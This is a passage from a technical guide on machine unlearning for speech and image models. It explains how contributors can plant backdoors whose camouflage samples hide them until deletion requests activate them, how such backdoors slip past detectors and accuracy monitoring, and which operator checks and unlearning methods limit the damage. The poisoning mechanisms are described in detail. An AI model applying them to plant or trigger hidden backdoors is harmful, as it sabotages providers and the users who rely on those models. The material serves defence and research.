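Even proof that the requesters wanted to do damage might not settle whether to refuse their requests. Some of the ten may want the recogniser to stop working for their accent, as a protest, and still have every right to withdraw their own recordings. A rule that delays clustered requests would also affect small groups most, because ten requests are easier to notice in a group of 20 than in a group of 500.

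The operator can respond to the damage without proving intent, which is the best answer to this objection. It should carry out the deletions and work out what caused the loss. In the example, 15.2 of the 18 points came from the operator's own choice of method, and it should repair that damage for the remaining ten speakers, whoever filed the requests. The other 2.8 points came from missing data, and the operator can try to replace that data by paying more people with the accent to record.

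This works less well in a boycott, because there may be nobody left to recruit. If so, the provider has to accept the loss and tell customers that the recogniser no longer handles the accent well. Keeping the withdrawn recordings' influence in the model isn't an acceptable alternative.

Fake accounts are a different problem, because someone who posed as ten speakers can also supply the replacement recordings and withdraw those a year later. In this case, the operator should investigate whether the contributors are real and separate people, which it can check, rather than why they left.

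## Backdoors that stay hidden until data is deleted

Retraining from scratch limits the damage from altered recordings and from genuine ones chosen to do harm, but it doesn't stop a backdoor that camouflage samples hide until they are deleted. Several research groups have demonstrated such backdoors on image models.

### How deletion activates a backdoor

Suppose an attacker wants a keyword model to output "start" whenever a recording contains a particular click. They contribute poisoned recordings of many different words, all with the click added and labelled "start". They also contribute camouflage samples, which contain the click but have correct labels. The camouflage samples train the model to ignore the click, which counteracts the link to "start" that the poisoned recordings teach.

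As a rough guide to which lesson wins, take the share of recordings with the click that have the attacker's label:

$$s = \frac{p}{p + m}$$

Here $p$ is the number of poisoned recordings and $m$ is the number of camouflage samples. With 50 poisoned recordings and 150 camouflage samples, $s$ is 25%, so the model does better in training if it ignores the click and relies on the word. A neural network doesn't count labels, but the formula shows why deleting correctly labeled examples can increase the influence of mislabeled ones.

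The provider then tests the model, which recognises clean recordings normally and also gets most recordings with the click right, so even a tester who happened to use the trigger might notice little. Software that scans models for backdoors can also miss this backdoor, because it generally looks for a pattern that reliably changes the model's answer. In *ReVeil*, Alam, Lamri and Maniatakos (2025) tried three published detectors on backdoored image models. All three detected a simple backdoor in a CIFAR-10 model when there was one camouflage image for each poisoned image, but missed it when there were five.

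After release, the attacker asks the provider to delete the camouflage. Every file in the request matches a stored recording, has the right label and belongs to the attacker. The provider deletes the files and updates the model. Now $m$ is zero and $s$ is 100%, because every remaining recording with the click has the label "start". The model learns to associate the click with "start", and the attacker can use the click at any time.

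Exact unlearning also activates the backdoor, because the poisoned recordings are still in the retain set, so the retrained reference model has the same backdoor. An auditor who checks the unlearning method by comparing the unlearned model with this reference will find that they match and correctly conclude that the unlearning worked, but won't detect the attack.

Finding only some of the poisoned samples may not be enough either. Schoepf (2024) studied this case in *Potion*. Full retraining without the identified samples undid 40.68% of the poisoning, because the new model learned the trigger again from the samples that were missed. Schoepf's method, which edits the trained model, undid 93.72%.

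### The attacks of 2022 to 2024

Di and others introduced camouflaged poisoning at a machine learning safety workshop in 2022. According to Alam and colleagues, an attacker using this method had to see inside the target model to make the poisoned and camouflage samples, which few outsiders could do.

*Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2023) describes BAU, an attack that needs no knowledge of the model or of other people's data. The trigger is a white square that covers about 2% of the image. Poisoned images contain a faint version of the square and have a wrong label, while camouflage images contain a stronger version and have the right label.

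In one experiment, the researchers added 50 poisoned and 150 camouflage images to MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. They then deleted the camouflage images in ten equal batches and retrained the model from scratch after each batch. The table shows the attack success rate at six points, along with results from clothing pictures (Fashion-MNIST), German traffic signs and CIFAR-10. All figures are percentages.

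| Camouflage deleted | MNIST, clean accuracy | MNIST, attack success | Clothing, attack success | Traffic signs, attack success | CIFAR-10, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.83 | 4.84 | 1.90 | 5.09 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 98.84 | 16.83 | 6.56 | 22.07 | 5.24 |
| 70 | 98.83 | 37.51 | 14.94 | 29.76 | 20.27 |
| 80 | 98.82 | 58.91 | 24.84 | 45.50 | 40.17 |
| 90 | 98.73 | 81.25 | 44.47 | 58.87 | 57.87 |
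| 100 | 98.80 | 93.92 | 88.95 | 78.03 | 77.66 |

Deleting half of the camouflage on MNIST raised the attack success rate only from 4.84% to 16.83%. Deleting the rest raised it to 93.92%. Clean accuracy stayed between 98.70% and 98.84% throughout, so a provider monitoring only accuracy would have had no warning.

Because of this slow start, a provider that scans for backdoors after the first few deletions and finds nothing can't assume that the model will still be safe after the last one. It has to repeat the scan after every update that removes training data, which Zhang and colleagues point out takes a lot of computation for scanners that reconstruct the trigger. Adding up each contributor's deletions over time also helps. No batch in the MNIST experiment contained more than 15 images, so none would have looked large on its own.

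Camouflage samples don't have to outnumber poisoned ones to hide a backdoor. On CIFAR-10, the attack used 300 poisoned images and 100 camouflage images, and the trigger almost never worked before deletion. As camouflage images were deleted, the attack success rate passed 50% when between 20 and 10 remained, so each remaining image was offsetting roughly 15 to 30 poisoned ones. This is probably partly because the camouflage images used a stronger square.

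Zhang and colleagues also built a version that targets a single picture. They contributed five slightly noisy copies with a wrong label and 10 to 15 with the right one. After they deleted the correctly labelled copies, the attack success rate on that picture and 50 new noisy copies rose from 0% to 100% on all four datasets. In speech, the nearest equivalent to a single picture is one person's recording of one phrase. A provider that searches new contributions for near-duplicates with conflicting labels should catch this version.

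*Backdoor Attacks via Machine Unlearning* (Liu et al., 2024) describes an attack that uses no camouflage samples. The attacker adds a trigger to a few images that already belong to the target class, so the labels stay correct, and later deletes those of their own images whose removal most strengthens the trigger. This hides the backdoor less well than camouflage samples do. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the attack success rate was already 37.4% before any deletion. If the attacker had contributed a tenth of the training data, deletion raised the success rate to 58.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 90.8% to 86.1%. If they had contributed half, the success rate rose to 86.3% and clean accuracy fell to 79.4%.

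In the version without poisoning, the attacker computes the trigger and the list of deletions together. An attacker who had contributed a tenth of CIFAR-10 reached a 72.3% success rate by deleting 2.1% of the training set, compared with 1.8% for random deletions and a random trigger. It's hard to tell how much of that success depended on the deletions, because the comparison also changed the trigger, and a carefully computed trigger can fool a model that nobody has tampered with.

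Huang, Mao and Zhong (2024) used camouflage again in *UBA-Inf*, designing it with influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects a model's predictions. They report a stealthier and more persistent backdoor, but the attacker needs extra data to train a substitute for the target model.

### What later attacks changed

Alam and colleagues wanted an attack that needs neither access to the model nor extra data. Their camouflage sample is $x + \Delta + \eta$, where $x$ is an ordinary image, $\Delta$ is the trigger and $\eta$ is faint random noise. The sample keeps the image's correct label. The table gives attack success rates in percent under exact unlearning, averaged over four kinds of trigger.

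| Dataset | Poison without camouflage | Poison with camouflage | After deleting the camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.06 | 17.89 | 99.31 |
| German traffic signs | 97.56 | 6.62 | 96.48 |
| CIFAR-100 | 95.65 | 9.24 | 93.75 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 95.96 | 11.57 | 95.23 |

Deletion restored the backdoor almost completely, but the attacker had to contribute a lot of data. The poisoned images amounted to between 1% and 10% of the clean training set, depending on the trigger, and each needed five camouflage images. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 clean training images, the attacker had to contribute between 3,000 and 30,000 images. With only one camouflage image per poisoned image, the attack still succeeded 52% to 63% of the time before deletion.

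*When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* has the attacker delete unaltered samples instead. The attack spreads a weak trigger signal over several classes during training, and unlearning those samples then amplifies it. The trigger already works some of the time before unlearning, with an initial success rate on CIFAR-10 of 28.3% in one of the paper's tables and 39.1% in another. The paper tests five approximate unlearning methods but not retraining.

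*Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (July 2026) argues that these earlier attacks assume too much. Attacks like BAU put false labels on poisoned samples, which a reviewer might notice. In UBA-Inf, the attacker designs camouflage for a ready-made backdoor, but the two would work better if designed together. In the clean unlearning attack, the attacker asks to delete samples they never submitted, so a service that lets people delete only their own data would reject the request.

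The objection about ownership matters most to an operator, because an ordinary account check stops one published attack. The objection about labels is fair to BAU and *ReVeil*, but not to the attacks by Liu and colleagues. Their poisoned images kept the correct labels, although the paper describes these attacks as generally relying on false ones. Their attacker also deleted only their own contributions. The attack's real weakness is that the backdoor is so visible before deletion.

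The July 2026 attack keeps every label correct and deletes only the attacker's own camouflage. It trains two networks. One adds a faint trigger, different for each image, to pictures from the target class. The other makes camouflage from pictures of other classes, partly by minimising

$$L_{\text{opp}} = 1 + \cos(g_c, g_b)$$

where $g_b$ is the gradient for teaching the model to give the attacker's label to a picture with the trigger, and $g_c$ is the gradient from training on the camouflage version of that picture with its true label. The cosine is −1 when the two point in opposite directions, which makes the loss zero. Training on the camouflage then pushes the weights away from the backdoor, and deletion removes that push.

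The paper compares this attack with earlier ones on CIFAR-10. Each cell shows the attack success rate before and after deletion, in percent. For a fair comparison, the clean unlearning attack could delete only files that were in the training set.

| Attack | SISA | First-order method |
|---|---|---|
| *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* | 8.91 → 89.01 | 12.67 → 87.87 |
| UBA-Inf | 14.69 → 89.32 | 17.36 → 54.09 |
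| Clean unlearning attack | 15.78 → 76.73 | 21.28 → 39.45 |

With the new attack, clean accuracy fell by only 0.6 points under SISA, from 91.39% to 90.82%, compared with 10 points under the first-order method. A provider that chose exact unlearning to protect accuracy would thus get a working backdoor that is even harder to notice.

The attacker also had to delete only 250 of the about 1,500 camouflage images, which made up 3% of the training data. Poisoned images made up another 1%. It isn't clear why the remaining camouflage no longer suppressed the trigger. In BAU, deleting half of the camouflage had little effect, but operators shouldn't assume that this holds in general.

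In control experiments with the first-order method, unlearning the original, unaltered versions of the same 250 images raised the attack success rate from 12.67% to 36.78%. Unlearning the camouflage itself raised it to 87.87%. About a third of the 75-point increase therefore didn't require removing camouflage. An honest unlearning request might partly activate a dormant backdoor in the same way, if the provider's approximate method disturbs whatever is suppressing it.

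Another control shows why a drop in accuracy is a poor warning sign here. Unlearning 250 random images from a clean model lowered its accuracy by 7.4 points, and unlearning the camouflage lowered accuracy by 10.1 points. An operator used to losses of about 7 points might well ignore a loss of 10.

The attacker in this paper has to train a model similar to the provider's, simulate its unlearning, and contribute about 4% of the training data. But the attack carried over to other types of image network and other unlearning methods, so the attacker doesn't have to guess the provider's network type or unlearning method exactly.

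In *BadFU* (2025), a malicious client in federated training trains on poisoned and camouflage samples, then asks the system to unlearn the camouflage samples, which activates the backdoor. Deletion can also turn off an active backdoor, as in *Injection, Attack and Erasure*.

### A trigger that a whole group shares

A click used as a trigger makes a model fail only when somebody plays the click. But a trigger could also be a trait that all members of a speech category share, such as an accent or the hum of a cheap headset. Activating that backdoor would cause targeted degradation, because the model would fail whenever anyone in the group spoke. No experiment has shown this with deletion, so what follows is inferred from separate results.

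A channel sound seems the easier of the two. Xin and colleagues used rain and other everyday noises to plant keyword backdoors. They only had to add and relabel training recordings, which a contributor could do. An attacker could add a headset's hum to recordings of "stop", label some of them "start", and supply correctly labelled ones as camouflage. Once the camouflage is deleted, the model might output "start" whenever someone with that headset says "stop".

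A voice or an accent is harder to use as a trigger. Krčo and colleagues made one actor's voice work, but they controlled the fine-tuning of the recogniser. Zhang and colleagues rejected natural traits as triggers for BAU because existing attacks that use them either put poisoned samples into every training batch or fine-tuned the model afterwards, and someone who only contributes data can do neither.

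Honest users create another obstacle. If the trigger is an accent, every correctly labelled recording from a real speaker with that accent works as camouflage, and the attacker can't delete it. With $h$ such recordings, the earlier formula becomes

$$s = \frac{p}{p + m + h}$$

In the regional keyword project described earlier, 12 islanders recorded each word twice, so $h$ is 24 for "stop". Suppose an attacker imitates the island accent, says "stop" in 50 recordings when prompted for "start", and also contributes 150 correct recordings of "stop". Before deletion, $s$ is 50 out of 224, or 22%. After the attacker deletes the 150 correct recordings, $s$ is 50 out of 74, or 68%. If the project had 400 islanders instead of 12, $h$ would be 800 and $s$ would be only 6% after the deletion.

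The formula is crude, and at two recordings per prompt the attack would need at least 75 fake accounts, which should attract attention on a small island. Still, it suggests that honest recordings protect large groups but not rare ones. A headset that went on sale after the provider collected its data would have no honest recordings. The formula also implies that real islanders could unknowingly help activate the backdoor by withdrawing their recordings.

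This version would at least be easier to detect than a click, because ordinary test recordings from the affected group already contain the trigger.

### What a speech test would have to establish

A keyword model with an added click would be the easiest place to start, because ordinary backdoors already work there. The image attacks used from one camouflage sample for every three poisoned samples to five for every one. If those ratios hold for sound, which still needs to be tested, the earlier estimate of 200 to 500 poisoned recordings becomes roughly 270 to 3,000 recordings in total, including camouflage. In the regional project, that many would normally come from 3 to 30 volunteers.

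A convincing test would have to establish that:

- The backdoor is dormant after normal training. The trigger should work about as rarely as it does on a model trained without poison, including on voices that the attacker never recorded. In the July 2026 image attack, it worked 12.67% of the time before deletion, against 3.93% on a clean model.
- Deleting only the attacker's own stored recordings activates it. The experimenters should retrain from scratch first, since that removes any doubt about the unlearning method, and report the attack success rate after each batch.
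- The deleted camouflage causes the rise. This requires deleting equally many honest recordings from the same model, and running the full procedure on a model without poison.
- The amount of data is realistic for a contributor, and people who listen to new recordings don't reject the poisoned ones.
- The trigger and the camouflage survive the service's own processing, and the trigger works when someone plays it in a room.
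- For targeted degradation, a natural trait can serve as the trigger even though honest speakers who share it remain in the training data. The experimenters would need to vary the number of those speakers and show that accuracy for everyone else stays nearly the same.

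## Checking a deletion request before acting on it

An operator can block some of these attacks before unlearning starts. It should check, in order, who is making the request, whether the recordings were in the training set, whether the requester contributed them, and whether the batch looks unusual. None of these checks reliably stops a contributor who withdraws their own genuine recordings to damage the model.

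### Four checks, in order

A login is usually enough to identify a customer with an account, perhaps with a confirmation by email in case someone else has taken it over. A voice sample is poor proof, because text-to-speech models can imitate a voice from a few seconds of audio. The identity check stops impostors, such as a stranger who poses as one of the two Scottish actors in the call-centre example and asks the company to delete half of its Scottish speech. It does not stop attackers who use their own accounts, and Alam and colleagues assume that any legitimate user can contribute harmful data and later ask the provider to unlearn part of it.

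To check whether a recording was in the training set, the provider needs a list of the recordings used to train each version of the model. If the provider stored a recording but never trained on it, the provider can delete the file without changing the model. *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* mentions hash-checking as a safeguard against requests to delete data that was not in the training set.

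The ownership check needs a stored link between each recording and the account that supplied it. Shared devices complicate this, because a smart speaker in a family kitchen also records children and guests. The account holder can reasonably delete everything in the account, but a guest who wants one recording removed has no account to log in to, so staff will have to handle such cases by hand.

For the last check, two numbers are useful for each speech category $c$:

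$$\text{concentration} = \frac{b_c/b}{n_c/n} \qquad\qquad \text{depletion} = \frac{d_c}{n_c}$$

The batch contains $b$ recordings, of which $b_c$ belong to the category. The training set had $n$ recordings at the last full training run, including $n_c$ from the category, and people have since asked to delete $d_c$ of those. In the earlier example, the training set had 100,000 recordings, including 2,000 from 20 speakers with an accent, and ten of those speakers withdrew 1,000 of the 2,000. Concentration is 50, because the accent makes up the whole batch but only 2% of the training set, and depletion is 50%.

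The operator needs to measure both concentration and depletion. A family of four leaving a group of 2,000 speakers can produce a high concentration but hardly any depletion. An attacker who spreads deletions over a year can keep concentration low in every batch, but depletion still adds up. It also helps to look for accounts that were opened in the same week, contributed mostly one word, or all requested deletion together.

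Keywords are easy to count this way, but accents are harder because many providers don't know which accent a customer has. Inferring it from the voice would create new and possibly sensitive data about people who are trying to have their data removed. An operator could instead invite contributors to state their accent when they sign up.

| Check | Altered recordings | Genuine recordings chosen to do damage | Hidden backdoor |
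|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Stops impostors | Stops impostors | Stops impostors |
| In the training set | Stops altered uploads if the match must be exact, but not alterations contributed before training | No effect | No effect |
| Ownership | Little further effect | Stops requests for other people's recordings | Stops versions that delete other people's data |
| Unusual batch | May flag a large request | May flag a concentrated request | May flag a large or sudden deletion of camouflage |

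A careful attacker can pass all four checks. In *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design*, the attacker deleted 250 camouflage images from CIFAR-10, all of which were their own and came from the nine classes other than the target. If the images were spread evenly, each class lost about 28 of its 5,000 images, and no sensible depletion threshold would flag that.

### Comparing an upload with the original

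Some providers will want to accept uploads, for example from people who no longer have an account. These providers can compare each upload with the stored originals and reject it if it differs too much. Huang and colleagues tested this check on images, and it failed against attackers who kept their alterations small.

They tried six ways of measuring the difference. Four used perceptual hashes, which are short codes that change only slightly when a picture does. One, called LPIPS, compared pictures using the internal features of a neural network, and one compared them pixel by pixel. A provider can use the hashes or the network's features without keeping the pictures, but needs the originals to compare pixels.

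The detector also had to accept honest copies, which the experimenters simulated by saving the original images as JPEGs at different quality settings. The attack used 100 altered CIFAR-10 images, with either no limit on the alterations or a cap on the total change to each image.

The reported measure is the area under the curve, the probability that the detector rates a random altered image as more suspicious than a random unaltered one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Most scores were above 0.7 when the alterations had no limit. When the alterations were capped, the scores often fell well below 0.5, while the attack became only slightly less effective. LPIPS was highly effective against unlimited alterations but was the weakest method against capped ones.

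A score below 0.5 means the altered images were usually closer to the originals than the honest copies were. A provider strict enough to reject the altered images would therefore reject most honest copies too. It could instead reject files that are suspiciously close to the original, but then it would turn away customers who kept a perfect copy, and attackers could evade the rule by re-saving their files.

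Speech probably has the same problem, although nobody seems to have tested it. A customer's copy of a recording may have gone through a messaging app that compressed it, trimmed the silence and changed the volume. These ordinary changes can easily be larger than a malicious, inaudible alteration.

### Unlearning the stored copy

Huang and colleagues suggest a protocol in which the provider uses the uploaded file only to find its own stored copy, then unlearns that copy. The provider does not need to tell an altered file from an unaltered one, because both lead to the same stored original.

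A speech service can usually avoid the need for uploads in deletion requests by giving every recording an identifier. The customer selects recordings in their account, the form sends only the identifiers, and the provider looks up the files. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses a similar design. A cryptographic commitment fixes each data owner's dataset in advance, and the owner requests unlearning by sending the positions of the unwanted items. The system is meant to protect owners from a dishonest provider, which might secretly add data or remove items that nobody named. But sending only positions also prevents the requester from submitting altered audio.

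When a service has lost the link between people and recordings, an audio fingerprint can help check a deletion request. The fingerprint typically records where the strongest peaks occur in the spectrogram, so it can still match a recording after compression or a change in volume. An ordinary file hash would no longer match, because changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash.

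Fingerprints are less reliable for short commands. Thousands of people may have said "stop" in under a second, and a badly compressed copy of one recording could match someone else's. An attacker might also alter a file until it matches a chosen victim's recording. The operator therefore has to check ownership again for any recording the search finds. If it can't establish ownership, it should ask the requester for more information, such as the date or device, before deleting the best match.

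Providers that have kept no audio can't use this protocol, but they can store a cryptographic hash of every training file and accept only uploads that match one exactly. This rules out files altered after training. It works for volunteers who still have the files they submitted, but not for most customers of a voice assistant, who never had a copy of what the device recorded.

If a provider has to unlearn the uploaded files, it could first re-encode them with a codec it chooses, which may remove some small alterations. No experiment shows that this works against an attacker who expects it, so it is a poor substitute for using the stored copy.

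In *From Anchors to Supervision*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a way for language models to unlearn without users uploading the data to be forgotten. They argue that such uploads are hard to audit, may leak sensitive text, and can include other people's data. In their method, MAGE, the user gives only a person's name or a short description. The provider repeatedly asks the model about that person and keeps the facts that come up often. The provider then uses those facts to generate questions and answers for the model to forget, along with others about related subjects for it to retain.

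They tested the method on real celebrities and on invented authors. In the celebrity test, gradient ascent with this generated data and no retaining term lowered the model's recall score from 0.678 to 0.537 for the people it was meant to forget, and from 0.690 to 0.638 for related subjects. A more aggressive unlearning method, also without a retaining term, lowered the scores to 0.330 and 0.404. With a retaining term, gradient ascent lowered them to 0.486 and 0.584 in one version and 0.541 and 0.616 in another, so the model still lost some knowledge of related subjects.

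This seems unlikely to work for a keyword model, which can't describe the people whose recordings it learned from. A model that answers spoken questions might be a better candidate. Identity checks would also matter more, because an attacker could harm someone else's data just by typing their name.

### Detecting camouflage samples

The stored-copy protocol doesn't help against hidden backdoors, because the camouflage is already in the training set. Zhang and colleagues designed two detectors to find camouflage in deletion requests. Both need only the model's output on the sample submitted for deletion, so the provider can run them before retraining.

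One detector measures how uncertain the model is. Because the poisoned samples counteract the camouflage during training, the model tends to be less sure about the camouflage than about clean samples. The detector measures this with the Gini impurity:

$$G = 1 - \sum_{k} P_k^2$$

where $P_k$ is the probability that the model gives to class $k$. If a keyword model gives "stop" 98% and two other words 1% each, $G$ is about 0.04. If it is torn between "stop" at 55% and "start" at 45%, $G$ is about 0.50, and the provider would treat the recording as suspicious.

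The other detector works only with sharded retraining. It takes the standard deviation of the probabilities that models trained on different shards give to a recording's correct label. A camouflage sample is in one shard, so the model trained on that shard may give that label a high probability while the others don't. With five models, an ordinary recording of "stop" might get 95%, 93%, 96%, 94% and 92%, a standard deviation of 0.01. A camouflage recording might get 97%, 30%, 25%, 35% and 28%, a standard deviation of 0.27.

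Zhang and colleagues tested the detectors on equal numbers of clean and camouflage images. The table gives the area under the curve for the white-square attack before any deletion.

| Dataset | Uncertainty, one model | Uncertainty, five shards | Disagreement, five shards | Disagreement, nine shards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.836 | 0.712 | 0.853 | 0.829 |
| Clothing | 0.767 | 0.652 | 0.837 | 0.813 |
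| Traffic signs | 0.836 | 0.645 | 0.763 | 0.698 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.919 | 0.789 | 0.820 | 0.755 |

The uncertainty detector did much better against the attack on a single picture. With one model, it separated the samples perfectly in 12 of 20 measurements. But sharding weakened both detectors. Zhang and colleagues suggest that each model has less data, so it fits its camouflage more closely and is less uncertain about it. The models also disagree more about clean images, which makes the camouflage stand out less.

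On MNIST, the uncertainty detector reached its best score, 0.962, only after 80% of the camouflage had been removed. By then the trigger already worked 59% of the time.

Attackers have since designed camouflage that is harder to detect. One of the 2024 attacks described earlier uses influence functions, and most of its camouflage gets past the uncertainty detector because the model classifies it about as confidently as clean images. The disagreement detector still catches much of this camouflage on digits and traffic signs, but not on CIFAR-10.

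The July 2026 attack should be hard for the uncertainty detector too. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* trains its camouflage generator so that the model classifies the images correctly. It also aims for the true label's raw score to exceed the attacker's label's by 5, which would make the true label about 148 times as probable. Both objectives should reduce the uncertainty that the detector looks for, although the margin is measured on a reference model trained without camouflage, so the provider's model may be less certain.

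For speech models, false alarms might mostly affect people the model already works poorly for. A keyword model trained on few recordings of the island accent will make uncertain predictions about an islander's "stop", and the uncertainty detector will flag that person's honest request. An operator could reduce this by comparing each recording with others from the same group, if it knows which group each speaker belongs to and the groups are large enough. Zhang and colleagues also tested only classifiers. A transcription model gives probabilities for a sequence of words, and someone would have to work out how to combine them.

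Newer detectors are scarce. Chen and colleagues, who studied attacks in federated training, wrote in 2025 that they knew of no defence against malicious unlearning, although Zhang and colleagues had published one two years earlier. Chen's group proposes monitoring gradients for unusually large updates, which a provider can do without hearing the recordings. But in the attack described in *BadFU*, the attacker's training updates look normal and the later deletion request is legitimate, so a detector that looks for abnormal updates may miss it.

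### Why most alarms will be false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a service gets 10,000 deletion requests in a year and 10 are hostile. Its detector catches 90% of hostile requests and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. The share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{10 \times 0.90}{10 \times 0.90 + 9{,}990 \times 0.05} = \frac{9}{508.5} \approx 1.8\%$$

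The detector flags 9 hostile requests and about 500 honest ones a year. If an employee takes 20 minutes to investigate each flag, the work takes about 170 hours a year, with more than 98% of that time spent on honest customers. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09% for half of the flagged requests to be hostile.

These assumptions are optimistic. If the suspicion scores of honest and hostile requests both followed bell curves of equal width, a detector would need an area under the curve of about 0.98 to perform this well. The uncertainty detector scored 0.836 on MNIST, so under the same bell-curve assumption it would catch only about 40% of hostile requests at a 5% false-alarm rate. Zhang and colleagues used equal numbers of clean and camouflage samples in their experiments, so their results don't show how many alarms would be false in practice.

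A second check helps if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. If the service investigates only requests that two such detectors both flag, it catches about 8 of the 10 attacks and also investigates 25 honest requests, so about a quarter of the requests it investigates are attacks. In practice the mistakes will often overlap, because both detectors may flag a recording with a rare accent.

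Attacks that need many accounts are easier to find. If the owner of 300 fake kitchen-timer accounts sends 300 of the 10,000 requests, the original detector would flag 270 of them and 485 honest ones, so 36% of its flags would be correct. The fake accounts also share a target word, which the operator can see by looking at the flagged requests together. It therefore makes sense to investigate groups of requests before individual ones.

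Since most flags are wrong, a flag should lead to more careful processing, not a refusal. Zhang and colleagues suggest either rejecting a flagged request or accepting it and scanning the model for a backdoor afterwards. The second option is the better default. The provider can also unlearn flagged requests separately from the rest to tell which batch caused any damage.

### What the law allows

Laws in many places also make deletion requests hard to refuse. In the European Union, Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to erasure in several situations, including when they withdraw their consent and the provider has no other legal basis for using the data. They don't have to explain why they want the data erased. The exceptions include legal claims, free expression and some research, but not the accuracy of a commercial model. An association that trains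 a model for research might qualify for the research exception, but only if erasure would make the research impossible or seriously impair it.

Article 12 sets the procedure:

- A provider with reasonable doubts about someone's identity may ask for the additional information it needs to confirm it. That doesn't justify asking every logged-in customer for a passport.
- It must tell the person what it has done without undue delay, and within one month at the latest. It can take two more months if the requests are complex or numerous, but must explain the delay within the first month.
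- It may charge a reasonable fee or refuse if a request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive", for example because it is repetitive. The provider has to prove this.

A flag that is right 2% of the time proves nothing about a particular customer. A large number of requests isn't enough by itself to justify a refusal either. In January 2025, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted a related rule about "excessive" complaints to regulators, and held that the regulator must show abusive intent and can't rely on the number of complaints alone. A provider with strong evidence that one person runs 300 fake accounts may therefore have grounds to refuse, but it should get legal advice first.

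In November 2025, as part of its Digital Omnibus, the European Commission proposed changing Article 12 to let providers refuse requests from people who abuse their rights for purposes other than protecting their data. The proposed change would apply to requests for access to data, not erasure, so it wouldn't help against the attacks described here.

It is less clear when the duty to erase extends from the stored file to the trained model. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, said in December 2024 that authorities must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. Given this uncertainty, an operator can immediately delete the recording from ordinary use and exclude it from future training, then update the model after checking the batch of requests. If it unlearns only once a month, it has to plan the checks around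 the deadline, because a customer who writes just after one batch may wait a month for the next.

An operator that holds back deletion requests because they look suspicious could be accused of undermining them if it keeps using the recordings in the meantime. In 2023, the US Justice Department, acting for the Federal Trade Commission, accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa recordings indefinitely and undermining parents' deletion requests. According to the complaint, Amazon kept written transcripts after parents had asked for deletion. Amazon agreed to pay a $25 million penalty, and the settlement barred it from using voice data covered by deletion requests to create or improve its products.

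### What it costs to keep recordings for checking

The stored-copy protocol works only if the provider keeps its training recordings. The disk space is cheap, but backups, access controls and staff cost more. Uncompressed speech at 16,000 samples per second and two bytes per sample takes about 115 megabytes an hour, so 100,000 hours take 11.5 terabytes and fit on one large hard drive.

The larger problem with keeping recordings to check deletion requests is privacy. Thieves could use a store of named recordings to clone customers' voices. The GDPR also requires providers to keep personal data no longer than they need it, and under its recitals, which explain the law's purpose, a provider should not keep data solely to respond to possible future requests. Once a provider no longer needs the recordings for training, it can't easily justify keeping them only to verify deletions.

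It would be worse to build a database of voiceprints to check that each requester is the person in the recording. The GDPR treats voiceprints used to identify people as biometric data, which it protects more strictly than ordinary recordings. The provider would have to collect this more sensitive data from everyone to delete some people's recordings, and a cloned voice might still pass the check.

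A more modest arrangement is to store encrypted recordings under random identifiers and keep the table linking them to accounts in a separate system. When a request arrives, the operator retrieves the recordings, unlearns them, and deletes the audio and the link. To calculate depletion afterwards, it needs only to know how many recordings it removed from each category and when. It may also need to keep a short record that it handled the request, but that record doesn't have to include the person's voice.

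## Choosing and running an unlearning method that limits the damage

A hostile deletion request can pass every check, so the operator also needs an unlearning method that limits the damage. No method protects against all three attack routes. Retraining makes altered uploads harmless, but an attacker can still do damage by withdrawing well-chosen genuine recordings, and retraining without the camouflage samples activates a hidden backdoor.

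Almost all of the evidence in this table comes from image models.

| Method | Cost | Ordinary damage | Altered uploads | Chosen deletions | Hidden backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | A complete training run | Only the loss from missing data | No effect | Only the loss from missing data, which can be large for a small group | Activates it |
| Sharded retraining | Less than a full run if deletions are few, but several models to store and run | From under 2 points to over 19 | No effect | Can flip single predictions and leave small groups outvoted | Activates it, but the attacker needs more samples |
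| Gradient ascent alone | Very low | Often severe | Over 90 points lost at worst | About 20 points lost on images made to be withdrawn | Probably activates it |
| Gradient ascent with a retaining term | Low | From almost none to severe | 89 to 97 points lost at worst | Little tested | Probably activates it |
| Influence-based updates | Low to moderate | Depends heavily on the settings | Little tested | Flipped at least 80% of targeted predictions | Activates it |

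### Retraining only the last stage

An operator should use full retraining when it is practical. The regional keyword project has 200,000 short recordings, or roughly 56 hours of audio if each lasts a second. One graphics processor can probably train a small model on that in hours, so monthly retraining is realistic.

A large speech recogniser is too expensive to retrain monthly, but its operator can arrange training so that only the last stage has to be repeated. *Fast Exact Unlearning for In-Context Learning Data for LLMs* (2024) suggests moving data that people may withdraw into the fine-tuning stage. A speech company could train its encoder on recordings that nobody has the right to withdraw, then fine-tune on customers' recordings. When customers delete some, the company discards the fine-tuned weights and repeats the fine-tuning on the rest. The unlearning is exact only if no customer's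 recordings went into the first stage. *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues, 2024) aims to make exact unlearning cheaper still by fine-tuning only a small number of weights.

### Sharding as a defence

Sharding forces an attacker to contribute more data, but it doesn't stop a hidden backdoor. Zhang and colleagues repeated their white-square attack on models trained with different numbers of shards, adjusting the number of attack images until the attack worked about equally well on each model. The attack images in the table are the poisoned and camouflage images combined.

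| Shards | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 attack images | MNIST accuracy | MNIST attack images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.21% | 400 | 98.68% | 200 |
| 3 | 83.20% | 1,000 | 98.62% | 600 |
| 5 | 81.29% | 1,600 | 98.32% | 800 |
| 7 | 79.83% | 1,900 | 98.03% | 1,100 |
| 9 | 78.36% | 2,500 | 97.76% | 1,500 |

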